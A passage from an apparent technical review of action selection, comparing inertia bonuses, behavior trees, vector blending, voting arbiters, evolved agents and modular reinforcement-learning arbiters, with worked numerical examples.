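With the bonus, the agent leaves after three bites. It arrives at the water with hunger at 7 and thirst at 15, takes six drinks, walks back and takes six bites. Its hunger is then 4 and its thirst 12, the same as when it first left. From then on, it repeats an 18-step cycle and neither need goes above 16. A bonus of 0.1 only delays the failure. The bouts settle at four bites and four drinks, and hunger reaches 20 on the 40th step.

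The bonus can also be too large. The drinking score at the food can't exceed 0.7, so if the bonus for eating is greater than that, the agent will keep eating until it dies of thirst.

Random choice weakens the bonus's effect. If an agent chooses in proportion to the scores, its chance of leaving after one bite is 52% without the bonus and 33% with it. If it chooses again at every step, it may also turn around halfway to the water. A designer who wants both variety and complete actions has to make the agent keep each choice for a while.

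### Bonuses, cooldowns and double thresholds

An inertia bonus makes the running action harder to replace. A cooldown prevents an action from starting again for some time after it stops. Double thresholds use one level to start an action and another to end it, as when the guard robot starts charging below 20% and stops at 100%. With the settings in the table, the bonus and the double thresholds both produce regular bouts of six bites and six drinks. With the cooldown, the agent takes one bite and six drinks, then dies of hunger as it reaches its food.

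| Method | Setting | Highest hunger | Highest thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, with the scores above | 0.2 | 16 | 15 |
| Cooldown, otherwise serving the larger need | 9 steps for each action | 20 (fatal) | 13 |
| Double thresholds, with drinking ranked above eating | Start drinking at a thirst of 12, stop at 3 | 16 | 15 |

The bonus and the double thresholds produce the same cycle, but they behave differently if the agent starts at its food with hunger at 18 and thirst at 12. With double thresholds, thirst is already high enough to trigger a trip to the water, so the agent leaves and dies of hunger two steps later. With the bonus, the agent compares hunger with thirst, so it stays and eats.

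That comparison requires a common scale. The size of a suitable bonus also depends on the other scores, so a designer who changes a response curve may have to tune the bonus again. Double thresholds work without a common scale and are easy to put into a tree, so they suit a battery or another need with clear limits.

A cooldown controls timing without regard to either need. In this example, it keeps the agent at the water until hunger is 17, which is too high to survive the three-step walk back. Games often use cooldowns for other purposes. Halo 2 used one to stop characters from throwing grenades again too soon, and Dill and colleagues use a 20-second cooldown to keep a character from repeating a gesture or a line of dialog.

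They also describe a kind of inertia that sets a minimum rank instead of adding a bonus. Their system ranks options before it compares their weights, and each option takes the highest rank among its considerations. In one simulation, soldiers search a woman's house, and by default she shouts at them, at rank 0. If they aim at her, pleading for her life gets rank 10. When they lower their weapons, the reason for pleading is gone, but the plea keeps a rank of 7 until it is complete, so she finishes it before shouting again unless something else of rank 10 happens. This resembles the busy signal that let Prescott and colleagues' robot finish a grasp after its sensors no longer detected the cylinder.

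An agent's commitment to an action also has to end when the action is complete. Dill and colleagues do this with a consideration that then multiplies the option's weight by zero.

Failure is harder to handle, even in a tree, where an action can report it. Suppose Drink returns failure because the water source is dry. The fallback passes the tick to Eat, and the agent takes a step toward its food. On the next tick it is no longer at the water, so the drinking branch makes it walk back. The agent then moves back and forth beside the dry source until something blocks another attempt.

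A cooldown that starts when the action fails would give the agent time to eat. Isla describes a more selective solution for searching in Halo 2. The character records that it failed to find a particular target, so it can give up on that target and still search for others. A thirsty agent could likewise remember which source was dry and try another.

### Utility nodes inside trees

Designers can combine the two methods by replacing some of a tree's fixed rankings with scores. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a game burglar who can escape from the police or fight them. With a fixed fallback, the burglar always tries to escape first, but a utility fallback can rank fighting first when the burglar has a better weapon. The rest of the tree keeps its fixed order, so the designer has only a few numbers to tune at a time, which weakens Isla's objection to scores.

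Two software add-ons add utility scores to behavior trees. Opsive's *Utility Selector* rescores its children on every tick and runs the one with the highest score, aborting the running task if another child overtakes it. This can make the agent dither between tasks unless the scores favor the one already running. Unreal Community Wiki's *Behavior Tree Utility Plugin*, for the Unreal game engine, lets the designer either run the highest-scoring child or pick one at random with probability proportional to its score.

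Scoring a single action is more straightforward than scoring a whole branch. In one proposal that Colledanchise and Ögren discuss, a branch takes the highest score among its children. This makes sense for a fallback, which can try the best child first. But it can overrate a sequence, because the valuable step may come after one that fails. For example, a sequence of unlocking a door and eating the meal behind it would get a high score even if the agent had no key.

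Probabilities of success are easier to combine. If two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a sequence of both succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a fallback succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The second calculation assumes the outcomes are independent, and both assume the agent tries each action only once, which isn't true of a robot that drops an object and picks it up again. The probability of success also doesn't measure how much the agent needs the result. Colledanchise and Ögren regard the right combination of probability, cost and time as an open problem.

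### Comparison with the basal ganglia model

A tick works much like the gating signal in the GPR model, since an action can run only while it receives one. But a tick is either present or absent, so a losing action gets none and can't pull the robot off course as a partly released controller can. The tree's structure sets the order of priority, whereas in the GPR model the order changes with the saliences.

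Utility scores resemble saliences. A response curve that rises steeply near a fatal limit has the same purpose as the urgency function of Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, and the inertia bonus has the same purpose as the GPR model's feedback through the thalamus. The bonus's effect is easier to predict because a competing action always needs the same lead in score to replace the current one. In the GPR model, the required lead varies with the level of salience, and very high saliences can disrupt selection.

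Every action in a behavior tree must report success, failure or running, so the designer has to decide what counts as finished and what counts as failed. The GPR equations have no direct equivalent of these return values. In the GPR model, success or failure can affect selection only by changing a salience.

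## Blending commands and coherence without a central selector

Most of the selectors described so far let only one controller drive the body at a time, but some robots combine commands from several controllers instead. Designs with a central arbiter also rest on the assumption that coherent behavior needs a separate component to settle conflicts. Evolved agents and one account of how the cortex makes decisions challenge that assumption.

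### Adding vectors

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed a well-known form of blending in the late 1980s. Each of his controllers, which he called motor schemas, continuously produces a vector that gives a direction of travel and a strength. The robot multiplies each vector by a gain, adds the results and follows the sum.

A schema for reaching a goal produces an arrow of constant length toward it. A schema for avoiding an obstacle produces an arrow pointing away from it, with length

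*G*(*S* − *d*)/(*S* − *R*),

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *S* the distance at which the obstacle begins to matter, *R* a safety margin and *G* the gain. The length is zero beyond *S* and infinite within *R*.

The robot curves smoothly around an obstacle that is slightly to one side, but if the obstacle is directly ahead, the goal and repulsion arrows can cancel. With *S* = 5, *R* = 1, *G* = 2 and a goal arrow of length 1, the repulsion at a distance of 3 is 2 × 2/4 = 1, and the robot stops. Brooks's exploring robot sometimes got stuck in much the same way. Arkin added another schema that produces small random arrows, which usually push the robot off the balance point.

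A worse failure occurs when two controllers give commands that are safe separately but unsafe when added. Suppose one steers 40° left of the obstacle and the other 40° right, each with an arrow of length 1. The sideways parts cancel and the forward parts add up to 2 × cos 40° = 1.53, so the robot drives straight at the obstacle on a stronger command than either controller gave. The GPR model can fail in the same way when its gates are partly open.

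### Voting on commands

Julio Rosenblatt's voting arbiter, developed at Carnegie Mellon University for self-driving vehicles, avoids this collision. Each controller rates every available steering command from −1 to +1. The arbiter multiplies each rating by its controller's weight, adds up the results for each command and carries out the command with the highest total. In this example, the obstacle controller has a weight of 0.8 and the goal controller 0.2.

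| Command | Obstacle controller | Goal controller | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Left | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Straight | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.62 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Hard right | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 |

A controller can express "left or right, but not straight ahead" with a set of ratings, but not with a single arrow. Although the arbiter is central and selects only one command, such as a hard right turn, that command can reflect the preferences of several controllers.

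Voting doesn't provide persistence. Hard right leads hard left by only 0.06, so a small error in the goal's direction could reverse the choice on the next cycle, and the robot might swerve back and forth until it hit the obstacle. The robot needs hysteresis as much as an agent choosing between food and water does.

The free-flow hierarchy, which did best in Tyrrell's comparison, applies the same idea to a whole set of needs. Graded preferences from both hunger and thirst flow down through every level, and the agent chooses only at the last level, where it picks a movement. In Tinbergen's hierarchy, by contrast, a choice at the top excludes everything in the losing branches.

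Adding the controllers' votes helps when one action serves two needs. Suppose one site has good food, another has good water, and a third has somewhat poorer supplies of both, all equally far from the agent. The eating controller gives the first site 10 votes and the third 7, while the drinking controller gives the second site 10 and the third 7. The third site wins with 14 votes, although neither controller ranks it first.

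Crabbe (2005), in *On Compromise Strategies for Action Selection with Proscriptive goals*, states when such a trip is the better choice. The combined value of the food and water at the third place, minus the value lost in travelling there, must exceed the combined value of the two better sources, minus the value lost in travelling to both. If the better sources are worth 10 each and travelling to both loses 12, the agent gains 8. If the food and water at the third place are worth 7 each and travelling there loses 4, it gains 10.

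### How much compromise gains

Tyrrell listed the ability to choose such compromises among 14 requirements for action selection. His other example was an animal that heads for food while avoiding a hazard. Crabbe calculated the benefit of compromise in a similar case, where an agent tries to reach a target near a predator.

The agent moves one unit per step. Reaching the target is worth 100 and being caught costs 100. Either the target or the predator may disappear at any step, and the predator may strike when the agent is near, with the main danger zone extending 20 units. Crabbe approximated the best possible behavior by covering the area with a grid and working outward from the target, repeatedly updating the value of each point until the values settled. He compared it with three simpler strategies:

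- "Direct" ignores the predator.
- "Max goal" serves one goal at a time, fleeing inside the danger zone and approaching the target outside it.
- "Skirt" also flees from inside the zone, but at the edge it moves along the boundary until the way to the target is clear.

The direct strategy did less than half as well as the others. The table shows how much better the optimal strategy did than the other two, averaged over 200 starting points and a range of settings. The last four rows separate the results by how the risk of a strike varied with distance.

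| Cases averaged | Gain over max goal | Gain over skirt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.6% | 0.1% |
| Starts on the far side of the predator | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Starts inside the danger zone | 26.2% | 0.01% |
| Linear risk, 40% per step at 10 units | 40.9% | 0.02% |
| Linear risk, 5% per step at 10 units | 13.5% | 0.1% |
| Quadratic risk, 75% per step at 10 units | 48.6% | 0.03% |
| S-shaped risk, 50% per step at 10 units | 16.7% | 0.2% |

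(Crabbe's text gives the overall gain over max goal as 26%, not 29.6%.)

The large gain over max goal comes mostly from avoiding dithering, so it is weak evidence for compromise. An agent using max goal enters the danger zone, flees, turns back toward the target and enters again, zigzagging along the edge. Skirt removes the zigzag and recovers nearly all the loss. It needs very little blending because the avoidance controller rates all movements that stay out of the zone equally, so the other controller can choose among them. A fixed ranking could work the same way if the higher controller ruled out bad commands instead of taking over the body.

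Inside the zone, the optimal agent often fled straight from the predator and ignored the target, because extra steps near the predator were risky. Under the steeper linear risk, an agent 15 units from a predator that is sure to stay has about a 52% chance of getting out unharmed by the shortest route. One extra step at that distance lowers the chance to about 42%. Compromise appeared inside the zone when the risk was low or the predator was likely to leave while the target might vanish soon. It also appeared outside the zone, where the agent changed course early to go around the zone.

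Crabbe had earlier studied an agent choosing between two targets that might disappear. There too, the optimal compromise did only slightly better than the best strategy that pursued one target at a time, and the other known compromise strategies did worse than that one-target strategy. He proposed that compromise is worth more in higher-level decisions, such as choosing a place with both food and water, than in choosing the exact direction of a step. This fits his results, but he hadn't yet tested it. The simulations cover only one agent, one target and one predator, so they don't show how much compromise gains an animal with many needs.

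*Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* found that an agent with a hierarchy of strategies outperformed fully parallel systems in Tyrrell's richer simulated world, which also counts against blending everything. Once the agent is following one strategy, it has fewer actions to compare. The paper argues that for complex agents, staying responsive to everything at once may not be worth the more complicated selection it requires.

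### Evolved agents with no selector

Seth (1998) removed the arbiter in *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection*. His simulated agent must avoid traps and regularly visit food and water. Links run directly from its sensors to its wheels. All the links are always active, and none is connected to another.

Seth later described the wiring in more detail. Each side of the agent has nine links. Each link converts a sensor reading from 0 to 100 into an output from −1 to 1, following a curve that the agent's internal levels can reshape. At each wheel, the agent adds up the outputs, passes the sum through an S-shaped function and scales the result to a speed between −10 and 10. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the more successful agents, shaped the curves. The evolved agents showed the full range of behavior that researchers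 associate with action selection, although no component selected actions.

The two-resource problem shows how persistence can arise in such a design. Food and water are ten steps apart, and each attracts the agent with a strength equal to the agent's need for it divided by its distance. The agent adds the two opposing pulls and moves one step in the resulting direction. It can eat or drink from one step away, and its needs change as before.

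Halfway between the food and the water, with both needs at 10, the pulls balance. If the agent is one step closer to the food, hunger pulls with a strength of 10/4 = 2.5, and thirst must exceed 15 to turn it around. Moving toward the food strengthens the food's pull, so the agent tends to persist even though it has no memory of what it was doing. An agent that starts next to its food with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9 takes five bites before leaving. Its bouts eventually settle at 16 bites and 16 drinks, the break-even length for an eight-step walk, and neither need goes above 34.

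*Selective attention enables action selection* similarly reports that robots learned to select actions effectively without a specialized internal mechanism when they were evolved to get as much energy as possible from what they ingested. These results show that coherent behavior in small tasks doesn't require a separate selector.

### Competition within the sensorimotor cortex

Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, makes a related argument about the brain. His *Cortical mechanisms of action selection* (2007) distinguishes choosing an action from working out its details, such as the direction of a reach. *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions* (Cisek and Pastor-Bernier, 2014) questions the classic view that a central executive, separate from sensorimotor control, chooses an action and the motor system then carries it out. A moving animal can't easily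 work this way, because its options and their drawbacks change with every step.

Cisek proposes instead that the brain simultaneously prepares several of the actions its surroundings allow, called affordances. These actions compete within the same parietal and frontal regions that guide movement. Other areas, including the basal ganglia, bias the competition with information about needs and likely rewards. Cisek and John Kalaska recorded premotor neurons in monkeys that saw two possible targets, then a cue showing which one to reach for. Neurons for both directions were active before the cue, and afterward the activity for the rejected direction died down.

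In Cisek's model, neurons that represent similar directions excite each other and those that represent different directions inhibit each other. Two nearby targets can therefore produce one movement between them, while two distant targets compete until one wins. A circuit like this would blend small steering corrections but could still choose whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* describes experiments in which people had to start reaching before they knew which of two targets was the right one. They initially aimed in the average direction of the two. Their brains could have averaged two prepared movements, or made a single plan to aim in the middle because that makes the later correction smaller. Aaron Wong and Adrian Haith tested this in 2017 by varying how fast people had to move, and found intermediate reaches only at speeds where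 they improved performance. This favors a single flexible plan over automatic averaging, at least in their task.

Cisek's account is also compatible with a central selector. Premotor activity could narrow to one option because competition within premotor cortex eliminated the others or because the basal ganglia released that option through the thalamus. The main difference between the two accounts is that Cisek treats the basal ganglia as one influence on the choice, while Redgrave and colleagues treat them as the place where the brain makes it.

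### Changing an agent without an arbiter

The usual reply is that emergent selection is hard to modify and extend. In the example with food and water ten steps apart, suppose a designer doubles the pull of food to make hunger count for more. At the food, the agent now stays until thirst is 18 times hunger instead of 9 times, so its meals also become longer. The agent will also stand at an empty dish forever if its sensors still register food, and the designer can't add a rule for giving up to an arbiter because there isn't one. Adding a third need changes the sum of the pulls at every point in the world.

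A separate selector is easier to change, as Redgrave and colleagues argued in the case of evolution, and its faults are easier to trace. For a robot whose builders will keep adding behaviors, these are better reasons to prefer a separate selector than the reduced wiring.

These arguments are weaker when a learning process does the modifying. Seth's genetic algorithm shaped the links and their combined effect together, so nobody had to construct a common currency for hunger, thirst and fear of traps. A designer who adds a need can run the algorithm again. But the new agent may lose the old one's useful behaviors, so the designer has to retest all of them. Seth's agent has only 18 links, so its success doesn't show whether this approach remains practical with dozens of behaviors. The reply is therefore a strong argument about engineering but weak evidence that any particular animal has a central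 selector.

### Inferring the mechanism from behavior

Seth separates behavior from mechanism. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* quotes his definition of behavior as "observed ongoing agent–environment interactivity", while mechanism is the structure inside the agent that supports it. Many mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, on a straight line between food and water, an agent that adds the two pulls moves exactly like one that follows only the stronger pull, provided both walk at the same speed, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even after watching many trips along that line.

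Intermediate movements are also inconclusive. Female crickets and frogs sometimes follow a curved path between two calling males. Crabbe suggests that this apparent compromise may occur because their hearing merges the two calls into one perceived source before any selection begins. When a goose is torn between taking offered food and recoiling, its neck trembles. Crabbe interprets this as two behaviors using the muscles at once, and considers it probably one of the least useful responses available to the goose.

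Behavior can still rule out some explanations. A rule without memory can't explain why an animal in the same place, with the same needs and stimuli, acts differently depending on what it was doing before. To test for this, an experimenter could pick up the agent on its way to the food and put it down at the midpoint. The agent with the two pulls would then choose by its needs alone, while one with internal hysteresis would tend to resume its trip. Resuming the trip would show that the agent has memory, but not whether that memory is in a central arbiter, the individual controllers or the connections between them.

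To locate the mechanism, an experimenter has to change the agent itself. *Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling* does this with an agent evolved to choose between two lights. One test froze the changes in the agent's connections at different moments, and another replaced its sensory input with random noise. To find a central arbiter, an experimenter would look for one component whose loss disrupts choices between many pairs of behaviors but leaves each behavior intact when it has no rival. In a network of mutual inhibition, cutting one link should mainly affect one pair. The rats whose basal ganglia output was silenced by a drug couldn't resist turning toward a touch, but they could still turn and bite. This partly fits a central arbiter, but showing that the basal ganglia arbitrate generally would require similar tests on many other pairs of behaviors.

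## Learned values and conflicts among reward-seeking modules

In most of the selectors described so far, a designer wrote the formulas for salience. Reinforcement learning lets a controller learn its own values from experience. The controller, or module, receives a numerical reward after each step, such as 1 for a drink, and learns which actions bring more reward. When several learning modules share one body, an arbiter has to combine what they have learned.

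Each module learns a value function, which gives the total reward expected from a state onward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward of 1 that is *n* steps away is worth *γ*ⁿ, where the discount *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. An action value, or Q-value, is the same total for a particular first action. With *γ* = 0.9 and water three steps away, a step toward the water has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729 for the drinking module. A step the other way adds two steps, so its Q-value is 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

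### Adding up the values

The simplest arbiter adds the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. This requires the modules' rewards to be on a common scale. Whether it works also depends on how the modules learn, a point made in two papers from the same year.

Suppose module *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ and the agent arrives in state *s*′. The two standard learning algorithms both move the old estimate toward a target, but the targets differ:

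Q-learning: *r*ᵢ + *γ* max *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *b*), over all actions *b*
Sarsa: *r*ᵢ + *γ* *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′).

When updating a module's values, Q-learning uses the next action that would be best for that module, while Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the arbiter chose and the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that summing the modules' values leads to the best overall behavior if every module runs Sarsa, and to worse behavior if each runs Q-learning. Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, also have their modules learn in the context of the whole task, because policies that are each optimal alone may combine badly.

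If all modules evaluate the same future course of action, the sum of their values is the value of that course for the whole agent, and choosing the action with the highest sum improves the course. But if each module evaluates a different future, the sum is the value of a combination of futures that one body cannot carry out.

The result also requires that the agent's reward be the sum of the modules' rewards and that the modules share one discount factor. Suppose the eating module discounts at 0.5 and the drinking module at 0.9, and the agent must choose between food worth 3 and water worth 1. When both are three steps away, the water has the higher discounted value (0.73 against 0.38). When both are one step away, the food does (1.5 against 0.9). An agent that plans to drink will therefore switch to the food when both are one step away, although its needs have not changed.

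Each module must also receive enough information about the world to predict what the arbiter will do. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, criticize Sprague and Ballard for not addressing this. A drinking module that receives information only about the water can't predict when hunger will take the agent elsewhere. But giving every module the full state removes much of the saving that made separate modules attractive.

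### Paralysis where three corridors meet

Q-learning modules can stop an agent from doing anything. For example, an agent may start where three corridors meet, with a reward of 1 three steps down each. Each module seeks a different one of these rewards, and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9. The agent can move or stand still.

If the agent stands still, every reward is still three steps away but one step has passed, so each module's Q-value is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and the sum is 1.968. If it steps into a corridor, one module's Q-value is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the other two have 0.9⁵ = 0.590 each, for a sum of 1.910. Standing still has the higher sum, so the agent stays where it is, and because nothing has changed at the next step, it never moves.

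Pushing it doesn't help, as the sums farther down a corridor show.

| Position | Forward | Stand still | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1.910 | 1.968 | – |
| One step in | 1.873 | 1.910 | 1.968 |
| Two steps in | 1.857 | 1.873 | 1.910 |

Even one step from a reward, the agent turns around and walks back to the junction.

For *m* corridors with rewards *n* steps away, standing still scores *mγ*ⁿ⁺¹ and moving scores *γ*ⁿ + (*m* − 1)*γ*ⁿ⁺². Dividing both by *γ*ⁿ, standing still wins when

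*mγ* > 1 + (*m* − 1)*γ*², or equivalently (1 − *γ*)((*m* − 1)*γ* − 1) > 0.

Since *γ* is below 1, this holds exactly when *γ* > 1/(*m* − 1), regardless of the length of the corridors. The threshold is 0.5 with three corridors and 0.25 with five. With two it is 1, so an agent with only food and water to walk to never gets stuck this way. In the three-corridor case, if someone carried the paralyzed agent to the end of one corridor, it would then collect the other two rewards by itself.

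The agent stands still because each module's value is calculated as if that module will control the agent from the next step on. Under that assumption, standing still delays each of the three rewards by only one step, since the agent would then go straight to it. But the agent can do no better than visit the corridors in turn, collecting rewards after 3, 9 and 15 steps. That is worth 0.729 + 0.387 + 0.206 = 1.322, and waiting one step first reduces it to 1.190, so with these correct values the agent moves.

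The hysteresis of earlier selectors would help only an agent that was already walking, because one that started out standing still would remain still. With a takeover factor of 1.2, an agent one step into a corridor would keep going, since 1.968 is only 1.05 times 1.873.

### Attractors and three ways to avoid them

Laroche and colleagues call a state like this junction an attractor. They find the same threshold of 0.5 for an agent that pushes against a wall indefinitely when there is a fruit in each of the other three directions. An attractor can also consist of several states, and the agent then keeps moving among them without reaching a goal. An observer could easily mistake this for ordinary dithering.

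Two needs are enough to create an attractor if satisfying one rules out the other. Suppose food and water are each one step away and the agent can have only one of them. With equal rewards and a discount of 0.9, taking either scores 0.9 and waiting scores 1.62. Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's donkey but note that the cause is different. A coin toss would break the tie between the donkey's options, but adding randomness to the agent's choice doesn't remove the fault because waiting still scores higher.

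Attractors cannot arise in a task where no action is ever worse for any module than losing one turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, since work on one job only delays the others. Walking doesn't, because a step toward the food is also a step away from the water. For tasks with reversible moves and no penalties, Laroche and colleagues prove that a discount of at most 1/(number of actions − 1) prevents attractors. This limit is stricter than necessary at the junction, where there are four actions, counting standing still. The limit there is 1/3, but any discount up to 0.5 would work.

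A low discount factor is therefore one remedy, but it makes the agent short-sighted. At 0.4, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.0001 of its immediate value. A second remedy is "agnostic" planning, in which each module values its states as if all future actions were random. The modules then evaluate the same future, so attractors disappear, but the agent will avoid a bridge because a random walker might fall off it. A third remedy is "empathic" planning, in which the modules evaluate the arbiter's policy, as with Sarsa. Laroche and colleagues prove that this reaches the optimum if every module sees the full state.

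They tested all three in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 76 positions, up to 75 fruits worth 1 point each, and two randomly moving ghosts that took away 10 points on contact. Each possible fruit location had its own module, which received only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there. Q-learning modules with a discount factor of 0.9 sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stayed until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same modules produced almost optimal play. With agnostic planning, the player rarely collected all the fruit. Empathic planning with a discount factor of 0.9 was also near-optimal, though it had some trouble with the last fruits. The proof did not apply to this test because the modules received too little information.

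A low discount factor is a less obvious choice when rewards are noisy. With noisy rewards, empathic planning did better than the short-sighted modules even when its noise had 100 times the variance of theirs, because short-sighted modules give distant fruits such a small discounted value that noise hides it.

### Obeying the module with the most to lose

In *W-learning* (1995), Mark Humphrys, then at Cambridge, had proposed an arbiter that doesn't sum the modules' values. He took from Brooks the idea of several controllers that could each run the robot alone, and had them compete for control. In each state, every module proposes its preferred action and has a number *W*, its expected loss if another module's action is taken instead. The module with the highest *W* controls the next action.

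Modules learn *W* from being overruled. If module *i* wanted action *a*ᵢ in state *s* and the agent did something else, its loss on that occasion was

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) − (*r*ᵢ + *γ* max *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *b*)),

the value it expected minus what it got and can still hope for. *W* is a running average of these losses. Q-values usually serve only to rank one learner's own actions. As Humphrys, in *Action Selection in a hypothetical house robot*, points out, they also show on which actions a module can compromise and on which it can't.

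An example with two sites and three modules shows how this rule differs from a sum. The food site has a good place to rest, and the water site has some food.

| Module | Value of food site | Value of water site | Loss if overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Drinking | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Resting | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 17 | 16 | |

Summing the modules' values sends the agent to the food. W-learning sends it to the water because drinking has the largest single loss, even though the combined loss for eating and resting is larger. Choosing the module with the highest value would give control to eating, although eating has a smaller loss than drinking.

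At the three corridors, W-learning gets the agent moving because no module assigns its highest value to standing still. A module whose reward is *d* steps away loses 0.19 × 0.9ᵈ if the agent moves away from it. At the junction all three losses are 0.139, so any small difference in the estimates determines which module wins. One step into the corridor, the winner's loss has risen to 0.154 and the others' have fallen to 0.125. The winner's lead keeps growing until the agent reaches the reward, so the agent keeps heading for the same reward even though the rule has no memory of its last choice.

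This does not cover persistence after arrival. If each bite makes the next less valuable, *W* for eating falls during the meal, and the agent can dither between food and water just as an agent that always serves its larger need can. W-learning also misses compromises. The agent never goes to a third site with decent food and decent water, because that site is neither module's first choice. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) compared eight arbiters, ranging from centralized, cooperative methods to selfish competition.

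### Can an arbiter be fair?

Both rules compare one module's numbers with another's, so scaling one module's rewards can change which action is selected, even though it doesn't change what any module would do alone. If the rewards for eating in the table are doubled, that module's loss becomes 6 and W-learning switches from water to food. The sum switches from food to water if the rewards for drinking are multiplied by 10.

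Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no arbiter can settle conflicts between modules fairly. Drawing on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, they argue that no rule for combining the modules' preferences into one ranking of at least three actions can meet five conditions. The rule should handle any combination of preferences. If every module prefers one action to another, the ranking should too. The order of two actions shouldn't depend on how modules rate a third. No single module should always determine the ranking. Changing the scale of one module's rewards shouldn't change the ranking.

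Majority voting uses only rankings, so changes of scale don't affect it, but it can produce cycles. Suppose the eating module ranks food above shelter above water, the drinking module ranks water above food above shelter, and the resting module ranks shelter above water above food. By two votes to one, food beats shelter, shelter beats water, and water beats food. An agent that decided every move by majority vote would keep walking from food to water to shelter and back to food for as long as these preferences lasted.

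How much this matters for a real agent depends on the premises. Dropping the condition on third options, which seems the most technical, can make behavior incoherent. Suppose the arbiter gives the modules equal weight by rescaling each one's values so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the table, food then beats water by 2 to 1. Suppose the agent then sees a third site, a trickle of water worth 2 to drinking and 0 to eating and resting. Eating's score for the original water site rises from 0 to 0.7 and resting's from 0 to 0.6, so that site now beats food by 2.3 to 2. The agent changes course because of a place it would never visit, and changes back when that place is out of sight.

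The condition on scale is easier to question. Multiplying the modules' values instead of adding them gives 100 for food and 126 for water. If one module's rewards are multiplied by 10, both products grow tenfold and their order stays the same. This rule also meets the other conditions, as long as all values are positive and zero has a fixed meaning. The impossibility result applies again if adding a constant to a module's values must also make no difference, or if some values are penalties. Multiplication also has the practical fault that, with Q-learning modules at the three corridors, it favors standing still at every discount.

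The deeper assumption is that the modules' rewards can't be compared. This is plausible for voters, because nobody has the authority to decide how much one person's disappointment counts against another's. But hunger and thirst belong to one agent, and a designer can ask how much each shortens the agent's life or interferes with its work. The agent also doesn't need to treat its modules fairly, so an escape module may reasonably be a dictator whenever it detects a predator. And because the theorem covers only single decisions, it leaves out the possibility that a drinking module that loses now will win later.

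The assumption is realistic when different people write the modules, which is the case Bhat and colleagues considered. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* finds that agents that add up their modules' preferences do worse when the reward scales are incomparable, so programmers can't freely combine modules written separately. Its solution is an arbiter that uses Q-learning to learn which module to follow. The arbiter needs its own reward, and whoever writes that reward decides how much each module's goal counts relative to the others. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a good arbiter, but building one takes more information than the modules' separate preferences provide.

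### One learner or four

A designer could avoid the conflict by training a single learner on the combined reward. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a single learner with a modular one on a larger version of the two-resource problem. Four resources lay at the corners of a grid and never ran out. The agent started in the middle with four internal levels at 0.5, each of which dropped by 0.004 per step, and had to keep them all near a set point of 5. It saw only its own levels and the cells around it, and it learned over one continuous run of 30,000 steps.

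The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, and its reward was the reduction in one overall measure of need. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one need, and an arbiter that added their Q-values. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it suited the single learner best.

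The two agents differed most clearly in how much they needed random exploration. Learners of this kind usually begin by acting at random, and the experiment varied the length of this phase from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner improved with longer phases, while the modular agent did equally well with all of them. With only one random step, the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between modules makes the agent explore. When hunger leads the agent to food, for example, the drinking module can learn about a place that thirst alone would not have led the agent to visit.

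These modules used Q-learning, the learning rule that can paralyze a summing arbiter. With four corridors, a discount of 0.5 would be above the 1/3 threshold for paralysis. The grid's layout may have prevented paralysis here, because each step from the middle brings the agent closer to two corners and farther from the other two. Under the assumptions of the corridor case, moving then scores higher than standing still at any discount.

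In a second test, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through and tracked the other three. Averaged over 50 runs, the single learner let them drift without clearly recovering, while the modular agent kept them steady. The published reward formula puts the single learner at a disadvantage, which weakens this evidence for modularity. The formula measures need as the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. Bringing one level from 2 units off target to 1 earns a reward of 3 if the others are on target, but only 0.033 if another level is stuck 15 units off. Each module's reward depends only on its own level, so a stuck level doesn't shrink the modular agent's rewards for the other three. Rewarding the single learner for the plain sum of the four separate measures would have made the comparison fairer.

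The follow-up journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better when the environment changed. They also balanced their needs better as the number of needs grew. The article attributes these advantages to exploration and more efficient representations.

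Laroche and colleagues offer independent support for the idea that separate values are easier to learn. They trained networks on 1,000 examples from a small fruit-collecting grid. When calculated exactly, the summed values of Q-learning modules led to much slower collection than the true optimal values. But the networks learned the summed values more easily than the optimal ones, and most easily when they had to predict each module's value separately. So a designer may accept a distorted objective because the agent can learn it, provided the discount factor is low enough to avoid attractors.

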